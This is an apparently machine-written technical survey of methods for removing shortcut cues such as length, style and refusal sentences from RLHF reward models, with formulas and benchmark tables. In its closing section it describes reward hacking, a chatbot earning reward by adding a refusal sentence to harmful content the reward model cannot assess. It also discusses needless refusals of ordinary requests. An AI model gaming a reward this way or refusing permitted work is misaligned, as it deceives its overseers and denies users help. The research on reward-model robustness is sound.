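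One solution is to train the model on the same responses under other prompts. Each prompt is given the chosen and rejected responses from two other pairs picked at random. The prompt's own two responses are each labeled better than all four borrowed ones, which gives eight new pairs. The borrowed responses are labeled as ties with one another, which gives six more. A response therefore wins under its own prompt and loses under others, so its length or opening can't explain both results.

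One study started with 700,000 general preference pairs and Gemma-2-9b-it. The resulting model reads two responses together and predicts the winner instead of scoring each response separately. To limit computation, the researchers ran an ordinary version of the model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set still grew to 2.4 million pairs.

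With borrowed responses in the training data, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 83.9% on RewardBench's Safety section and from 51.5% to 65.6% on its harder chat questions, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The researchers also added an artifact, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", to 10% of the chosen responses. They then had both models pick the best of 8 or 64 responses, some of which had the same phrase added. The model trained with borrowed responses picked those with the phrase less often than the other model did. The researchers did not plant or test a refusal as an artifact.

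### When the borrowed response is safer

Suppose a user asks how to make a nerve agent, the rejected response explains how, and the response borrowed from another prompt is a recipe for lentil soup. *RRM* would label the nerve-agent instructions as preferred because they are relevant to the prompt, even though they are the more harmful response.

Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected response is still acceptable, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. This is reasonable for most general chat but false for pairs in which a developer asked for a harmful response. The soup recipe should lose because it is useless to the user, but a borrowed "I can't help with that" would also lose, even though it would be a good answer to the nerve-agent question.

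In a dataset made only of safety pairs, labels that prefer a harmful response to a safe one would be common. Each prompt has one original pair in which its safe response beats its harmful one, and it gains two in which its harmful response beats a borrowed safe one. If the invented set were expanded this way without the filter, the best fixed reward for a refusal sentence would fall from 6.1 to about 0.2, and the best fixed reward for a perfect measure of harmlessness would also fall to about 0.2. The method treats the two alike because it defines harm that is visible without the prompt as a context-free artifact.

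A large network could fit all the new labels by ranking responses by relevance first, then ranking the relevant ones by harm. It could also rank the relevant ones only by whether they refuse, and the borrowed responses would do little to prevent that. Either way, it would learn to prefer relevant harmful answers to irrelevant harmless ones.

The ties have a similar problem, since the soup recipe and the nerve-agent instructions would be labeled a tie if the prompt were a question about tax. The filter could make this worse. If the ordinary model correctly judged the recipe safer, its prediction would be far from the tie label, so the filter would keep the pair.

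The improvement on RewardBench doesn't rule this out, because the Safety section compares responses written for the same prompt. Only about 27,000 of the original pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, the one source built for safety, so most of the borrowing happened between ordinary conversations.

Responses borrowed from other prompts are most safely used to train a separate model of relevance or helpfulness. To use them for harmfulness, a developer would have to label each new pair by its content, ranking a harmless response about soup above harmful instructions even if the soup response is irrelevant to the prompt. Those labels would be correct, but they would no longer balance refusals between preferred and rejected responses, because most of the safe responses available to borrow would be refusals.

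### Ties made by editing

A tie is more reliable when both responses have the same content. A developer can take a harmful response, make a copy with a refusal sentence added, and label the two equally harmful. If $m$ is the gap between their scores, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln \sigma(m) + \ln \sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is smallest when $m = 0$. Adding 100 of these ties to the invented set lowers the best reward for refusing from 6.1 to 2.9, and 1,000 lower it to 1.0. Once the reward model also measures harm, it no longer needs refusals to rank the original pairs, and the ties then pull the refusal reward to zero. Unlike reversed pairs, ties can't push it below zero.

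*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) examines which ties to use. Moya and others had already shown that more preference data of the same kind does not remove a learned artifact, because the artifact stays correlated with the label. Ties reduce reliance on the artifact, but many have almost no effect. A tie's effect on the model is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the two responses, so a tie with a gap of 4 points has about 19 times the effect of one with a gap of 0.1.

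The simpler method trains a model on the ordinary pairs, scores the candidate ties, and keeps those with the largest score gaps. The other method estimates how much each tie affects the model's reliance on the artifact, which requires gradients and more computation. The two methods performed similarly in most tests.

The language-model tests used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter chatbot rather than a separate reward model. In one test, the safe response in each PKU-SafeRLHF training pair was always preferred and usually had more emojis than the harmful one. In the test pairs, the safe response usually had fewer. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy without emojis. With 500 ties, the chatbot ranked 68.4% of the test pairs correctly when the ties had the largest gaps and 59.3% when they were chosen at random. In a similar test with hotel descriptions, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%.

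Even with well-chosen ties, the chatbot got nearly a third of the emoji pairs wrong. The method also requires a known edit that changes only the artifact. Refusal sentences are unusually suitable for this because a program can add one to a harmful response without removing any of the harm.

### Penalising named features

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, put the correction into the loss. They call their method PRISM, but it has nothing to do with the PRISM dataset. The developer first lists the shortcut features. A program measures simple ones such as length, and GPT-4o scores others, such as flattery of the user, from 0 to 10. In simplified form, the loss for a pair is

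$$-\ln \sigma(\Delta - \lambda_1 K) + \lambda_2 \sum_j c_j^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. $K$ is a kernel that measures similarity. It is 1 when the two responses have the same listed features and near 0 when they differ greatly, so the first term requires a wider gap when those features can't distinguish the responses. The second term penalises $c_j$, the correlation between the reward and feature $j$ within a batch of training data. Since $\lambda_1$ never exceeded 0.1, the kernel can raise a pair's gradient by only about 5% when the two scores are equal, so the correlation penalty may account for more of the effect.

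The method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench's Safety section to 91.1%, compared with 87.8% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. On RM-Bench, its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, but it got 90.6% of the easy comparisons right and only 46.9% of the hard ones, in which the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. A reward model that ignored style would have similar scores on both, so style evidently still decides many individual rankings despite the near-zero correlation across all responses.

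Ye and colleagues did not list refusals as a feature, and listing them would be risky. In the invented set, a reward model that measured harmlessness perfectly would have a correlation of 0.88 with the refusal sentence, because most safe responses refuse. It would therefore be penalized as if it were heavily biased. Calculating the correlation separately among safe and among harmful responses would avoid this.

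*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to work without naming the shortcut features. It divides the reward model's internal representation into two parts and computes the reward from only the first. It also trains a second predictor to infer the preference from the other part, and changes that part until the predictor fails. The aim is for length, flattery and similar features to end up in the unused part. But a refusal sentence that predicts nearly every label would help the second predictor, so training would remove it from the unused part and probably move it into the part that determines the reward. The method can't identify such a strong cue as an artifact from preference pairs alone.

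### Measuring sensitivity during training

*DynaCF*, by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), reduces the weight of pairs whose ranking seems to depend on style. Before training, a program makes up to four edited versions of each chosen response in ordinary chat and safety data. The edits remove formatting, repetition or filler, or make the tone more neutral. At each training step, the current reward model scores the original and the edited versions. The sensitivity $s$ is the average change in the gap between the chosen and rejected scores, plus a penalty for edits that reverse the ranking. The pair's weight in the loss is then

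$$\max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

If two edits change the gap by 0.3 and 0.5 points without reversing the ranking, the weight is 0.6. The edited responses never become training examples.

They trained two sizes of reward model on HelpSteer3, a general set of human preferences, and reported these accuracies:

| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, safety | RewardBench, safety | RewardBench 2, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
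| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 41.3% | 80.5% | 78.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 50.0% | 88.7% | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 49.8% | 90.2% | 82.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 54.4% | 91.3% | 84.3% | 81.8% |

Training took about 12% more computation. The repeated measurement was essential. When Liu and colleagues fixed the weights before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, below the 69.0% from ordinary training.

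The reason safety improved is less clear. With only the default editing rules, which safety examples use, the smaller model scored 84.9% on RM-Bench's safety questions. Adding special rules for mathematics and code raised the score to 88.7%, even though those rules don't apply to safety examples. Some of the gain may therefore come from random variation or a general improvement in the model.

The method can detect only the kinds of shortcut covered by the edits the developer writes, and none of these edits covers refusals. Adding one would not be simple, because deleting the refusal from a one-sentence response leaves nothing, and the program discards empty edits. A pair with no valid edit keeps its full weight, so the method would not correct for the plainest refusals. Even if all 882 easy pairs in the invented set had the minimum weight of 0.1, the best reward for refusing would still be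 $\ln(88.2/2)$, about 3.8.

### Reweighting pairs by their effect on a benchmark

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, weight training pairs according to the benchmark results they want. They first train a reward model normally, then sample many slightly different versions of it. If the versions that do better on a training pair also do better on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve performance on those comparisons. A pair's susceptibility is the estimated effect of its weight on a benchmark loss, which they calculate from the covariance between the pair's loss and the benchmark loss across the sampled versions.

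Next they set a target, such as higher loss on easy comparisons and lower loss on normal and hard ones, and solve for the smallest changes to the pairs' weights that should achieve it. Some weights come out negative, and for those pairs they swap the chosen and rejected labels. Finally, they train a new reward model on the reweighted data.

They tried this with Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 Skywork pairs. One target had three parts, for easy, normal and hard comparisons overall. A second had fifteen, with separate goals for chat, code, mathematics and the two safety sets. The accuracies, averaged over five training runs, were:

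| Test | Ordinary training | Three-part target | Fifteen-part target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| Should-refuse, easy | 99.1% | 92.8% | 98.3% |
| Should-respond, easy | 96.3% | 52.2% | 94.6% |
| Should-respond, hard | 74.9% | 89.1% | 84.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

Removing a preference for style is expected to cause some loss on the easy comparisons, where that preference had been helping. The collapse on should-respond prompts, where a helpful answer should beat a needless refusal, seems to have a different cause. With the three-part target, the reward model did far better when the helpful answer was the plainer one, which suggests that it had begun to penalise length.

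Wang and colleagues traced most of the collapse to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs teach a reward model that some refusals are needless. Their average weight had dropped to 0.27, and 27% of them had negative weights, so in those pairs the refusal was now labelled as the better response. About 60% of the drop in weight came from length, and the rest seemed specific to refusals. Resetting these weights to 1 and retraining shrank the loss on easy should-respond comparisons from 44 points to 13, without reducing the gain on hard comparisons.

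The fifteen-part target avoided the collapse but lowered the RewardBench 2 score more. It also swapped the labels of 18% of the pairs, up from 5%. The target and the main test both came from RM-Bench, and the team consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent check.

The developer doesn't have to name the shortcut, but needs a benchmark on which the shortcut causes errors. RM-Bench has no harmful responses that begin with a refusal, so it can't be used to target the refusal shortcut. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, not including retraining. The same weights improved results on hard comparisons by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model, gained up to 13.2 points on hard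 comparisons without retraining.

### Keeping the ability to recognise refusals

A reward model whose score includes helpfulness must still recognise needless refusals to penalise them, even after it stops treating refusals as proof of safety. The guards that Feng and colleagues repaired suggest that a model can lose most of the shortcut and keep this ability.

Refusals are also useful cues when the content is hard to judge. Suppose a reward model can assess the harm in only 900 of the 1,000 invented pairs. It will get about 950 pairs right if it guesses on the other 100, and about 994 if it uses the refusal sentence for them instead. A developer who only wants to rank existing responses might reasonably keep this cue. Keeping it is riskier in RLHF, because the chatbot can earn the reward by adding a refusal sentence to harmful content that the reward model can't assess.

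Edits can also remove safety information by mistake. For example, a rule that softens confident wording could weaken the warning "No, never mix those two cleaners." A good reward model should lower its score after that edit, but DynaCF would count the change as sensitivity to style and give the pair less weight. Labeling the two versions a tie would be worse, because it would train the reward model to ignore the difference. Before using such edits, a developer should have people confirm that both versions are equally safe for the prompt.
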